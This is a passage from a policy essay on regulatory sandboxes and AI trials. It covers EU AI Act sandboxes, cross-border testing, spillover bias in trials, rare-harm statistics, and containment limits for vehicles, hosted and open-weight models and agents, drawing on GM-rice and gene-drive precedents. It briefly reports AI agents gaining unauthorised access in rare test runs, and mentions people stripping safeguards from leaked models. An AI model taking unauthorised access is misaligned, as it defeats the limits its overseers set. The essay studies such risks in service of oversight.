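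The Commission's draft allowed such a choice. An applicant needed a registered office or branch in the EU, but not necessarily in the country running the sandbox. A company from outside the EU could also apply if it paid a fee and appointed a representative who could be held liable.

Mutual recognition strengthens the incentive, because lenient guidance from one authority can protect a firm from fines in all 27 countries. The host country also bears little of any harm that results from its leniency. If 2 per cent of a firm's customers live there, about 98 per cent of any harm to customers falls on people elsewhere, while the host country may keep the jobs and investment.

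The usual reply is that firms want credible approval. A start-up can show investors and cautious customers a report from a respected authority, but a report from an authority known for admitting any applicant would do little to persuade them. French inspectors must take both reports into account but can give more weight to the careful one.

The FCA's experience offers some support for this reply. Cornelli and colleagues found that firms that entered its sandbox raised more money, possibly because investors treated admission as a stamp of approval. But their study compared firms inside one country's sandbox, so it has no data on firms choosing between a strict regulator and a lenient one.

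A round of joint testing that financial regulators organised in 2020 came closest to letting firms choose their regulator. About 30 of the 38 applicants asked to work with the UK's FCA and about as many with Singapore's regulator, while 20 chose Abu Dhabi's financial centre and 18 chose Dubai's. This suggests that firms did not mainly want light supervision, although London and Singapore are large financial centres where firms would want customers anyway, and applicants could name many regulators on one form with little extra effort.

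Regulatory arbitrage has also clearly occurred outside the EU. Minicircle, for example, offered its gene therapy in Próspera, where it could treat paying customers without the FDA's approval. But a company gains much more from avoiding drug approval than from finding a regulator that interprets the AI Act leniently, so this case is weak evidence about the EU's sandboxes.

Nobody has data on arbitrage between the EU's AI sandboxes, because firms have had almost no sandboxes to choose from, so Marcelin's warning is a prediction. Once most countries have opened theirs, in 2027 or later, the annual reports could list each applicant's home country and the sandbox it chose. If many firms applied to the same few foreign authorities, and other countries later had to correct those firms' products unusually often, that would be good evidence of arbitrage.

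Many firms may decide that no sandbox is worth the trouble. Ahern (2025) notes that applicants may worry about confidentiality. A firm that follows the official technical standards does not have to share its plans with a regulator, and its product is presumed to comply, which a sandbox cannot offer. This weakens the argument that firms will choose a sandbox for its leniency or for approval they can show investors, since sandboxes offer little leniency and no formal approval.

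Governments may compete even if firms rarely shop around between jurisdictions. In *Regulatory Lag, Regulatory Friction and Regulatory Transition as FinTech Disenablers*, Ahern (2021) saw a real danger that EU countries with cumbersome or incomplete rules would fall behind in financial innovation. A minister who fears this may press the authority to admit more firms to its sandbox, even if no firm has threatened to leave. Arbitrage is probably a modest risk for the AI Act's sandboxes and a larger one where a government can waive a rule that costs companies a lot.

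### Joint tests by financial regulators

Regulators can avoid relying on each other's judgement if they all approve the same test. Financial regulators tried this through the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), which the FCA launched in January 2019 after consulting on a "global sandbox". Stephen Scott, whose company Starling Trust took part in its pilot, told Snaith and Kay of the Open Data Institute that "data flows across borders, regulators act within borders."

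The pilot produced no tests. According to GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing* (2020), 17 regulators received 44 applications and chose eight firms to develop testing plans. After about six months, none of the eight had a plan that met each jurisdiction's criteria. Some firms' products were not ready, and others lacked a local partner. This was a particular problem for companies selling compliance software, because they could enter many national sandboxes only with a regulated financial firm.

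The application process was also tiring because firms applied separately to each regulator, four to six times on average and up to 14 times in some cases. The regulators had assumed that "cross-border testing" needed no definition, but some applicants only wanted an introduction to a foreign regulator.

The regulators fixed much of this for the next round, which opened in October 2020. They agreed on a definition, created a single application form, published a guide to each country's requirements and gave every firm a lead regulator as its main contact. GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022) reports that 23 regulators took part and received 38 applications. Nine firms developed testing plans, and two ran tests.

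The number of firms that reached the planning stage had barely changed, because the new form reduced the paperwork but kept the national criteria. A firm had to meet the criteria of every regulator in whose territory it wanted to test. These differed; for example, only some regulators accepted firms without a licence. The regulators had said beforehand that they would not harmonise their rules.

A rough calculation shows why few firms got through. The FCA accepted about 34 per cent of applicants to its own sandbox in the first year. If three equally selective regulators decided independently, only about 4 per cent of firms would satisfy all three (0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34). The true figure would be higher because a firm that is well prepared for one regulator tends to impress the others too, but each additional regulator can only lower it. A firm that failed in one country could sometimes continue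 with the others, though its test then covered fewer countries.

In one of the two tests, the Canadian company Bedrock AI tried out software that searches corporate disclosures for signs of misconduct or crisis. Its four regulators were the securities authorities of Ontario, Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec, so the test crossed provincial borders but not national ones. In the other, the Polish company Business Reporting - Advisory Group developed sustainability reporting templates with six regulators, including those of Lithuania, Bahrain and Bermuda. Neither test involved a financial product for the public.

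Both products mainly helped regulators do their work, and a mistake was unlikely to cost consumers money, which probably made agreement easier. Most applicants in the round sold technology for compliance or supervision, which many countries do not license. The results therefore offer little guidance on a joint trial of something riskier, such as an AI agent that makes payments.

The Bedrock test had an effect beyond its participants. The company later worked with Australia's securities regulator, which had not taken part in the test, and won an Australian government grant.

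GFIN's regulators proposed improvements for future rounds, such as choosing a common theme and agreeing in advance on confidentiality and staffing. Allen's sceptical 2025 review of sandboxes still used the 2020 round as its example of cross-border testing.

EU financial regulators designed a similar procedure. Under the European Forum for Innovation Facilitators' framework (EFIF, 2021), a firm uses a common form to name the authorities it wants to work with, and other authorities can ask to join. The authorities then share the main results and lessons with the forum. This should help regulators reach similar views over time, but each country keeps its own sandbox.

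Legal advice spreads between jurisdictions more easily than permission does. Bird & Bird's *European Blockchain Sandbox* describes the scheme of that name, in which companies discussed legal questions with national and EU regulators. The scheme does not grant waivers, so the regulators did not have to agree on one. It completed three rounds and published the last report in February 2026.

GFIN and the AI Act differ on when a second country can intervene. Under GFIN, each regulator had to agree before a test could take place in its territory, which protected the public but stopped nearly every test. The AI Act lets one authority run the trial and gives the others their main powers later. This will allow many more trials, but people in the other countries will have to rely on a regulator they did not choose.

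### The EU's common principles for sandboxes

The Council Recommendation of December 2026 extends cooperation beyond AI. In its announcement of 9 September, the Commission said that the lack of a common approach to sandboxes causes fragmentation and uncertainty, and proposed a shared framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover (Europalov, *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon*, 2026). The AI Act has its own sandbox rules, so the framework should not change the Madrid start-up's position.

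Member states agreed on the recommendation on 4 December. According to The Brussels Times, they should set clear conditions for taking part under the recommendation, which could cover eligibility, liability, intellectual property, confidential information and a strategy for bringing the product to market. Under the recommendation, they should also keep paperwork low and have procedures for stopping experiments that fail or could cause harm. It also includes guidance on collecting and analysing results.

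It deals with borders mainly by encouraging countries to run sandboxes together. These countries would agree on how to permit the experiment, how to divide responsibilities and which legal arrangements apply. If Belgium and the Netherlands jointly tested delivery robots, for example, they could decide in advance who may order the robots off the road.

None of the measures The Brussels Times describes specifically covers a purely national trial that affects another country. If the Netherlands alone tested the robots and one injured a pedestrian in Belgium, Dutch officials could stop the trial under their own procedures, but only once they knew about the injury. A duty to inform the neighbouring country would add little burden, but the recommendation is not binding, so compliance would depend on goodwill.

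Divissenko argues that the proposal could go beyond administrative coordination and help build a shared European innovation culture. This is plausible if governments use sandboxes to identify unnecessary rules, repeal them and share the results. A country could then drop an outdated rule without repeating its neighbour's trial.

But sandboxes do not simplify the law by themselves. Canada's long-running waivers for crypto platforms show that regulators can run a sandbox for years without writing general rules. A national government also cannot repeal an EU law that hinders a product. The recommendation will simplify regulation only if officials act on what they learn, and its guidance on evaluation is the part most likely to help them do so.

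### How the sandbox itself spread

Regulatory sandboxes have spread to more countries than most of the products tested in them. More than 50 countries now have one. Snaith and Kay report that the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN) grew from 12 organisations to 50 in about two years.

In the EU, the idea soon spread beyond finance. The European Parliament began calling for sandboxes in 2019, and the Commission included them in its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. FARI (2025), a Brussels institute for AI research, notes that several EU laws of 2024 provide for sandboxes, in fields from net-zero technologies to cyber resilience. It considers the AI Act the most ambitious of these laws because the Act requires every member state to have a sandbox.

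The spread of regulatory sandboxes between jurisdictions is a policy spillover, and it has been slower than the spread of AI capabilities. Open-weight models have recently matched the abilities of closed ones within three to ten months. Five years passed between the FCA's sandbox and the European Commission's proposal, and EU countries have until August 2027 to open theirs. The slower spread gives governments more time to learn from the original sandbox, though they do not always use it. The Commission made its proposal before Hellmann and colleagues published their sceptical findings on the FCA's sandbox.

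A government that fears falling behind may want a sandbox mainly because its neighbours have one, before it knows whether sandboxes work. Marcelin cites a World Bank warning that extra administration and a lack of resources can outweigh the benefits. This is a particular danger for a small authority that copies a large one's scheme.

Copying also changes a policy more than it changes a model, because a government that copies the FCA's sandbox does not get the FCA's powers. The FCA limits the size of a test through the start-up's licence, but most AI companies need no licence. The EU adopted supervised trials but not licence-based limits, which were the main reason the FCA's trials stayed small.

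Governments can usually reverse a policy, unlike the release of a model's weights, but Honduras found that doing so can be expensive. The EU's AI Act requires member states to have a sandbox, so a state that considers its own a waste of money cannot do without one, but it can share the cost by joining a sandbox with other countries.

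## How spillover distorts what a trial measures

A government that bases a law on a trial needs to know what would happen if everyone adopted the product or policy. Most trials estimate this by comparing people, firms or cities that received it with others that did not. The second group shows what would have happened to the first without the trial, but only if the trial did not affect the second group.

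### The assumption behind the comparison

Interference occurs when treating one unit changes another's outcome. A unit can be a patient, a company or a city, and treating it means giving it whatever the trial is testing. In the notation of *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025), *a*ᵢ is the treatment of unit *i* and *a*₋ᵢ is the list of everyone else's treatments. With interference, the outcome *Y*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) depends on both, but it reduces to *Y*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) when other units' treatments make no difference.

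The statistician David Cox set out the no-interference assumption in 1958, and most applied studies still rely on it, according to *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026). A trial of a blood-pressure drug usually satisfies the assumption, because one patient's tablets do not change another's blood pressure. A vaccine trial may violate it, because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect people in the comparison group.

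### An example with two cities

Suppose two cities both score 100 on an index of output. City A adopts an AI system, which directly raises its score by *d* = 10 points. City B does not adopt it, but spillover changes its score by *s*. A researcher who compares the two cities finds a difference of (100 + *d*) − (100 + *s*), or *d* − *s*.

If both cities adopted the system, each would gain *d* + *s*, its own direct effect plus the spillover from the other. The government wants to know this second figure, but the trial measures the first.

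| Spillover *s* | City A | City B | Measured difference, *d* − *s* | Effect of adoption everywhere, *d* + *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 110 | 104 | 6 | 14 |
| −4 | 110 | 96 | 14 | 6 |

Helpful spillover makes the system look worse than it is, and harmful spillover makes it look better, in both cases by twice the size of the spillover.

If the technology spreads fully, *s* equals *d* and the measured difference is zero, so a useful system appears to do nothing. The formula then gives 20 as the effect of adoption everywhere, but it assumes that the two effects can be added together. If people in City B are using the same system without official permission, formal adoption there would add nothing, and the true effect is 10.

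An effect that reaches both cities equally cancels out when their scores are compared. Suppose criminals obtain a copy of the system and their frauds lower each city's score by 5 points. City A now scores 105 and City B 95, and the difference is still 10. More data from these two cities would not reveal the fraud's effect, because subtracting one score from the other always removes it.

Choosing City A by lottery would have prevented the bias in China's trials, where ministries picked richer places, but it cannot stop cities from affecting each other afterwards. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* cites a 2006 result by Michael Sobel that a policy can look beneficial even when it harms both the group that receives it and the group that doesn't. For example, suppose both cities start at 100 and City A adopts a policy that changes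 its own score by *d* = −2 and City B's by *s* = −5. City A falls to 98 and City B to 95, so comparing them suggests that the policy produced a 3-point gain. If both cities adopted it, each would fall by 7 points.

The remedy is to add a third city, City C, far enough away for its score to stay at 100. Subtracting City C's score from City A's gives the direct effect, and subtracting it from City B's gives the spillover. Economists have run two large field experiments on this principle.

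### Job counselling in France

In 2007 the French government began paying private agencies to counsel graduates under 30 who had been out of work for about six months or more. An agency could earn up to €2,100 per person, but most of that was paid only if the client found a job lasting at least six months and stayed employed. Counselling might create jobs, or it might help one graduate take a job that another would have got.

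To test whether job counselling helps some job seekers at the expense of others, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used two lotteries in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* They sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, the first lottery assigned each area a different share of eligible graduates to be offered counselling (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent). The second lottery chose which graduates would receive the offer.

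The main analysis covers 11,806 graduates who did not report having a job at the start. After eight months, those offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have found a stable job than graduates in the same areas who were not offered it. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials of social policy, points out that researchers running an ordinary trial would have made only this comparison and concluded that the programme was a short-term success.

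Graduates in the counselling areas who received no offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in areas with no counselling. Compared with graduates in those areas without counselling, an offer raised a graduate's chances by only about 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. After 12 months, graduates with an offer also no longer had an advantage over those in the same area without one.

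The evidence of displacement is weaker than these figures suggest. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and Crépon and colleagues could not show that it grew as more graduates were offered counselling. They had little chance of detecting this, because only 35 per cent of those offered counselling enrolled, and eligible graduates made up only about a fifth of young job-seekers. The losses were also concentrated among men, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain.

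On the other hand, displacement was strongest where jobs were scarce, as the researchers' economic model had predicted. In the most competitive markets, J-PAL puts the loss for graduates who were not offered the programme at 7.7 points. Job-seekers outside the eligible group may also have lost out, but the researchers had no data on them. Some displacement is therefore likely, though its size is uncertain. The 2.5-point gain would have been a poor forecast of a national programme's effect.

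The Madrid start-up's recruitment test would have the same problem. In the earlier example, applicants who let the software rank them had a 12 per cent chance of an interview, against 7 per cent for those who refused. A simple comparison shows a benefit of 5 percentage points. But if all 100 applicants agreed, they would still be competing for ten interviews, so their average chance would be 10 per cent and the benefit would disappear.

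### Cash transfers in Kenya

Spillover can also help people outside a trial. Between 2014 and 2017, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural western Kenya, about three-quarters of what a recipient household normally spent in a year. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) measured the effects across 653 villages. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and chaired its board.

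This experiment also used two lotteries. The first assigned groups of neighbouring villages to a high or a low category. The second chose two-thirds of the villages in high groups and one-third of those in low groups. Every household with a thatched roof in a chosen village received money, and no other household did.

About a year and a half after the transfers began, recipients were spending $294 a year more than similar households in villages without transfers (all spending figures are adjusted for Kenya's lower prices). The estimated gain rose to $339 when the researchers allowed for money flowing in from nearby villages. Households that received nothing were spending $335 more, an increase of 13 per cent. Most of them did not qualify for the transfers, so a comparison limited to eligible households would have missed their gain.

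The money reached non-recipients through local businesses. Recipients spent more at shops and mills, whose owners and workers then had more to spend. Many firms had only one worker and about two customers an hour, so they could sell more without raising prices. Average prices rose by only 0.1 per cent. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar transferred raised local economic activity by about $2.50.

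The gap between $294 and $339 is well within the margin of error, so it does not prove that the simple comparison was too low. The gain for households outside the programme is much better established, but it may not carry over to a national scheme. The money came from donors outside the region, whereas a government would have to tax or borrow, which could reduce spending elsewhere.

Villages were also too small to treat as separate units. The average household lived within 2 kilometres of seven other villages, and business revenue depended largely on how much money had reached the surrounding area. Egger and colleagues warn that studies which treat each village as isolated may therefore get the wrong answer. The French researchers had a better case for treating their areas as separate, because only 17 per cent of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it.

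### Why the share treated matters

Let *T*(*p*) be the average outcome of treated people in an area where a share *p* of the population is treated, and *U*(*p*) the average outcome of untreated people there. An ordinary trial measures *T*(*p*) − *U*(*p*), the difference between treated and untreated people in the same area. The spillover on untreated people is *U*(*p*) − *U*(0), which researchers can measure only if some areas have no treatment. Measuring the effect of full adoption, *T*(1) − *U*(0), also requires areas where everyone is treated.

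Treating intermediate shares of an area's population shows how spillover changes as the share rises. If untreated people lose 1 point when a quarter of their area is treated and 2 points when half is, displacement is probably growing in proportion to the share treated. If they lose nothing until three-quarters are treated, a trial that treated a smaller share would not have detected the displacement.

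A capped trial keeps *p* close to zero. If 250 patients in Utah renew their prescriptions through Doctronic, clinics will hardly notice the lost fees. If most patients did so, some clinics might close, and people who had never used the software would have to travel further to see a doctor. The cap protects outsiders during the trial, but it also prevents the trial from measuring how wider use would affect them.

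The trials in earlier sections rarely had a comparison group that was unaffected by the intervention. The two UK sandbox studies, for example, compared participants with firms that could copy what the regulator had accepted. Varying the share treated would require many separate places to let a lottery decide how much of a technology they get. The French trial had 235 job markets under one employment agency, but the EU's 27 countries each have their own sandbox plans.

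### Harm too rare for a small trial to show

A trial can also miss harm to its own participants if the harm is rare. Suppose an AI adviser gives dangerous advice with probability *r* each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no dangerous advice in *n* uses is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With 1,000 uses and a rate of 0.3 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent. A trial with no dangerous advice in 1,000 uses is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, or about 3,000 cases in a million uses.

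Medical researchers call the shortcut the rule of three. If an event never occurs in *n* cases, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule's use in drug regulation and warns that it can make a side effect seem more common than it is. The figure of 3,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero.

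Utah's first threshold could establish little about the rate of dangerous errors. By the rule of three, if doctors checked 250 renewals and found no dangerous error, the rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. If only 50 of those renewals were for one group of medicines, the rate for that group could be as high as about 6 per cent. Utah now requires 250 cases for each group, which lowers the upper limit to 1.2 per cent for every group, but ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without an error.

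Events in AI testing can be rare enough that a trial would probably miss them. Unauthorised access occurred in about one in 23,500 runs in Anthropic's tests. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would show no such incident about 96 per cent of the time.

A harm that also occurs without the product is even harder to detect. Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 normally has a serious reaction and the software doubles the rate. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, the expected result would be two cases with the software and one without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the standard formula, the trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

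All these calculations assume that somebody would notice the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly, and for how long, the researchers looked for it. If Utah hears nothing about a patient who moved to Idaho, it can include the renewal in its total but can't classify it as safe.

Caps therefore make rare harms harder to detect. A trial capped at 200 customers limits the damage to 200 people but cannot rule out a harm that affects 1 customer in 100.

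### Which AI outcomes allow a clean comparison

Diagnostic error is one of the easier outcomes to measure. Using AI to read one patient's scan does not change whether the next patient has a tumour, and later tests can show whether a diagnosis was correct. Interference can still arise through the doctor. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) proves that when people change how they respond to an algorithm's advice over time, one case can affect decisions about later ones. For example, a radiologist who gets AI help with every second scan may become less careful with the others. Assigning the system to whole hospitals rather than individual scans would largely avoid this, but the trial would need more patients.

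Effects on local employment are much harder to measure, because workers compete for the same jobs and can move between them. Several American studies compared occupations that use AI more with those that use it less and found no clear relative fall in employment. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, asked how large a fall those results could have missed.

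Workers report that an hour of AI use saves them a little over a third of an hour. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would fall by about 0.36 per cent for every 1 per cent of working time that involves AI. Meng and Chen's main calculation does not rule out a fall of up to 0.39 per cent. A finding of no clear effect is therefore compatible with employers turning all the saved time into job cuts.

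Even that calculation assumes that displaced workers do not affect the comparison occupations. Suppose two occupations have 100 workers each. AI removes ten jobs from the first, and five of those workers find new jobs in the second. The occupations now have 90 and 105 workers, a gap of 15, although total employment has fallen by only 5.

An AI tool on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work, shows how such a tool can affect people who don't have access to it. In April 2023 the site gave workers on certain paid plans a tool that wrote cover letters tailored to each job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found weak evidence that access raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5 per cent.

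Employers could not tell who had used the tool and began to give less weight to tailored letters. The link between a well-tailored letter and a reply weakened by 52 per cent, and it also weakened for letters written without the tool. Employers relied more on workers' past ratings, which may have hurt newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, so a trial that reported only the 5 per cent gain would suggest, without support from the site's data, that giving everyone the tool would put more people in work.

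Fraud is difficult to measure because criminals choose their targets. Suppose two banks each lose £100,000 a month. One installs an AI detector and cuts its monthly losses to £70,000, but criminals turn to the other, whose losses rise to £120,000. Comparing the two banks shows a benefit of £50,000 a month, but together they have saved only £10,000. The FCA would need data from banks outside its trials to see this. When criminals use AI, they can attack both banks from anywhere, and the comparison may show no difference.

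The information people see is perhaps the hardest outcome to isolate. If researchers switch off a social network's recommendation algorithm for one user, she still sees posts that her friends found through it. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that such experiments tend to underestimate effects, and that researchers should assign whole networks of friends to the same condition. This approach works better for a small, closed community than for a public figure whose followers belong to many different networks.

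The AI system can also spread the effect between groups. If a recommendation system learns from all its users, what it learns from the treated group may change what it shows the comparison group. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) notes that this shrinks the measured difference. Updating the model in batches delays the effect but doesn't remove it. Doctronic's adviser could have the same problem if the company trains it on the outcomes of Utah's patients while using patients elsewhere as a comparison.

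People who do not use AI are becoming harder to find. Participants in an AI study can open a commercial chatbot at home, and search engines may show them AI answers they did not ask for, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns. A drug trial normally avoids this problem because its comparison group cannot buy the experimental drug. If an AI system would improve results by 10 points, but 40 per cent of the comparison group secretly use something equally good, the measured gain falls to 6 points.

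*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends monitoring who uses AI, keeping the same version of the model throughout, and assigning whole teams or classes together when their members are likely to share the AI. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether the guidelines as a whole produce better studies. The precautions work best in short trials. With a diffusion lag of six months, the comparison group in a 12-month trial could get a similar ability elsewhere for the second half. The measured benefit would then shrink even if the product worked as well as before, and researchers would need a month-by-month record of AI use in both groups to see why.

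## Which limits can hold for which AI systems

A trial's limits work only while somebody can enforce them. The authority itself sets the limit on rules, so that limit is much the same for every AI system. Whether the limits on participants, territory, time and scale can hold depends on the kind of system and who controls it.

### Vehicles and enrolled patients

Geofenced vehicles are the easiest case. The limits on territory, scale and time all hold, because the company controls where its cars go and can keep them in the depot when the permit expires. Only the limit on participants does not fully hold, because the cars also affect other road users, who never enrolled.

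Either the company or the regulator can stop a robotaxi trial, and the company can then recall every car and replace its software. Stopping the trial has to include clearing the cars from the road, because a robotaxi that halts in traffic is a hazard. Stopping doesn't undo any injuries, and the company can keep what the software learned and use it in other cities.

Doctronic's prescription trial in Utah is an example of a decision tool used on enrolled patients. The limits on participants and time hold. A cap on scale would also hold if Utah set one for the final stage, because the company counts its renewals. The territorial limit fails once patients travel.

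Utah's AI office or the company can stop the whole trial, and a doctor or pharmacist can stop a single renewal before the patient receives it. Recalling tablets from people's homes is harder. If the software issues 1,000 90-day renewals a month, each to a different patient, about 3,000 patients will still have tablets from those renewals when the trial ends. But the company knows who they are and can warn them. Stopping the trial doesn't undo any harm the drugs have already done, or erase anything the company's AI has learned from the results.

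### Hosted and open-weight models

The maker of a hosted general model can enforce a time limit by switching the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The maker can also limit scale by rationing accounts and questions. Limits on participants and territory are weaker because people can get around them with VPNs, shared accounts and resellers.

A trial of a general model is also hard to confine to one purpose. If a state waived its rules on legal advice for a chatbot, the same chatbot could still answer users' questions about medicine and tax, which the waiver would not cover.

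The maker can stop the trial, and so can a government with power over the maker. Other governments can only block the service in their own countries. Withdrawing the model ends access to it, but users keep its answers, and rivals keep any models they have trained on those answers.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, the limits on participants, territory, time and scale all fail, because nobody can stop every copy. A trial of whether the model is safe to release therefore has to finish while only the developer hosts it.

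By contrast, if a clinic tests a service built on an already public model with 200 patients, it can keep the service within the same limits as Doctronic's. Ending the trial stops the clinic's service, and the trial does little to spread the model because anyone could already download it.

### Agents connected to outside systems

An AI agent tested with 100 users can still affect thousands of other people, because it can send many messages or log in to many systems for each user. A limit on scale therefore has to cover the agent's actions and spending as well as the number of users. The territorial limit fails if the agent can reach systems abroad, unless the operator restricts it to systems whose owners have agreed to the test.

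The operator can stop the agent by cutting off its access, but only after noticing a problem, and in the UK's AISI test noticing took three days. The owner of an outside system can also block the agent. A bank may be able to reverse a payment, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a private file to a stranger. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, other people can build similar agents that the operator does not control.

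| System | Limits that hold | Limits that leak | Who can stop the trial | What they can recall | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geofenced vehicle | Territory, time, scale | Participants, because other road users never enrolled | The company or the regulator | The cars and their software | Injuries; what the software learned |
| Decision tool for enrolled patients | Participants, time; scale if there is a cap | Territory, once patients travel | The authority or the company | The tool and any unfilled renewals | Tablets already supplied; injuries; what the AI learned |
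| Hosted general model | Time; scale if the maker rations use | Participants, territory | The maker, or a government with power over it | Access to the model | Answers, and models trained on them |
| Open-weight model | None of the four after release | All four | Nobody, for every copy | Only the developer's own downloads and services | Copies and altered versions |
| Connected agent | Time, once somebody notices a problem | Participants, territory and scale, unless its access is restricted | The operator; owners can block it from their own systems | Its access and some payments | Disclosed data, messages and damage |

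### Rice that outlived its field trials

Field trials of genetically modified crops are a precedent for testing things that copy themselves. In December 1998, Aventis CropScience began field tests of LLRICE601, a rice genetically modified to survive the company's weedkiller. The tests started in Puerto Rico and continued in four southern states, according to farmdoc, a University of Illinois service on farm economics. Aventis never sought approval to sell the rice. Bayer, which bought the business, said it had abandoned the project in 2001, according to *Gene-Altered Profit-Killer*, a news article published during the crisis that followed.

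In January 2006 Riceland, an American rice cooperative, found traces of modified DNA in commercial rice. The US Department of Agriculture announced the contamination in August. About six grains in every 10,000 were modified. Investigators learned that the modified rice, LLRICE601, and a conventional variety called Cheniere had grown at the same Louisiana research station from 1999 to 2001, but they could not establish how LLRICE601 had got into Cheniere. SeedQuest, an agricultural news site, published their findings.

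American officials said the rice posed no danger to health. The damage came when some foreign buyers banned certain American rice or demanded tests. Rice futures fell by nearly 14 per cent. The US Government Accountability Office's report *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008) cites an environmental group's estimate that this and a second rice contamination cost between $741 million and $1.285 billion worldwide. Greenpeace, which wanted to ban trials of such rice, publicised a figure of more than $1.2 billion. The true loss is uncertain because many things affect the price of rice, and campaigners had a reason to stress the upper end.

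In July 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle the claims of about 11,000 farmers, but still denied negligence (DW, *GM rice settlement*, 2011). *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination* (Endres and Johnson, 2011) reports that every verdict up to then had found the company negligent. Farmers could claim for the fall in the market by documenting how many acres of rice they had planted, without proving that the modified rice had reached their own fields.

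USDA approved LLRICE601 for unrestricted growing in November 2006, after it was already in the food supply, as FoodNavigator-USA's *USDA identifies rice in latest GM contamination* (2007) notes. The approval settled the rice's status in American agricultural law, but other countries had their own rules. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency tested American long-grain rice at the border and suspended the tests after finding no LLRICE601 at reportable levels, according to its *Update importer restrictions regarding LLRICE601* (2007).

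### Testing mosquitoes that spread a gene

LLRICE601 spread by accident, but some scientists want to release mosquitoes designed to spread a genetic change. A gene drive makes a mosquito pass a chosen gene to more than the usual half of its offspring. A few insects could then spread the gene through a wild population, for example to stop the mosquitoes from carrying malaria.

The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) recommends testing most of these mosquitoes in four phases. Researchers begin in the laboratory, then move to outdoor cages or isolated sites, then to larger open releases, and finally to monitoring after a country adopts the method. The framework calls for criteria at each phase for deciding whether to begin the next.

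These phases are hard to separate for the gene drives that spread most easily. If a few mosquitoes escape from an outdoor cage, the gene could establish itself in the wild. WHO therefore advises treating a cage in a region where the species lives as the first stage of field release, and authorising it as such. Later tests become progressively larger releases. The most important safety decision comes before the mosquitoes leave the indoor laboratory.

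WHO also suggests that researchers consider starting with a self-limiting version, whose modification fades from the population unless people release more mosquitoes. Researchers can learn from it while they can still end the experiment. WHO warns that stopping a gene-drive trial without good cause after the first small release could prevent anyone from observing the longer-term effects. Nobody had released gene-drive mosquitoes when WHO published this advice, so it was untested in the cases where it matters most.

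An AI developer can withdraw a hosted model but can't recall weights once it has published them, much as self-limiting mosquitoes die out after releases stop while a gene drive can keep spreading. The developer should therefore make the hardest decision before publication, even if it expects few downloads. Monitoring should continue after the trial ends, since the genetically modified rice LLRICE601 turned up about five years after Bayer said it had dropped the project.

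### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI is in two respects easier to contain than seeds and mosquitoes, which reproduce without help. Model weights ordinarily stay where they are until a person copies them, and running a large model takes expensive chips.

People want copies of AI models, whereas nobody set out to obtain the genetically modified rice LLRICE601. They will look for a leaked model, remove its safeguards and adapt it to new tasks. A model file can also reach another continent in minutes, while a gene drive can spread only among mosquitoes that can breed with each other.

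The rice was also easier to find and remove. A laboratory could detect its DNA at very low levels, and the American rice industry recommended testing all certified seed and not planting the Cheniere variety in 2007. No test identifies an AI model's answers, or other models that imitate it, as reliably, and no authority can check every private computer for copies.

The harm also differed. Farmers lost money mainly because foreign buyers refused the rice. A copied AI model can help someone commit fraud or break into a computer. Approving the model afterwards, as USDA did with the rice, would not help the victims.

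### What each safeguard confines

Hosting a model instead of releasing its weights is the most effective way to confine copies. It also lets the developer correct the model, limit its use or switch it off later. However, users then depend on the developer, and outside researchers find the model harder to examine. Hosting also does not prevent distillation.

Enlarging a trial in stages limits how many people face a fault before anyone finds it. Suppose a prescription tool makes one dangerous renewal in 1,000 and doctors notice every one. A first stage of 250 renewals has only a 22 per cent chance of including a dangerous one, but a second stage of 2,500 has a 92 per cent chance. If the authority went straight from 250 renewals to 100,000, it could expect about 100 dangerous renewals. Stages work only if the authority can refuse the next one, so they are little use once the model's weights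 are public.

Rules fixed in advance make that refusal easier for officials who, as Allen warns, may have come to want the firm to succeed. An agreement could require that, after one dangerous renewal, a doctor must again approve every case. WHO recommends an independent monitoring board for trials that measure effects on disease, and such a board would also take some of the decision away from the people who want the trial to succeed. But officials can write stop rules only for harms they have thought of.

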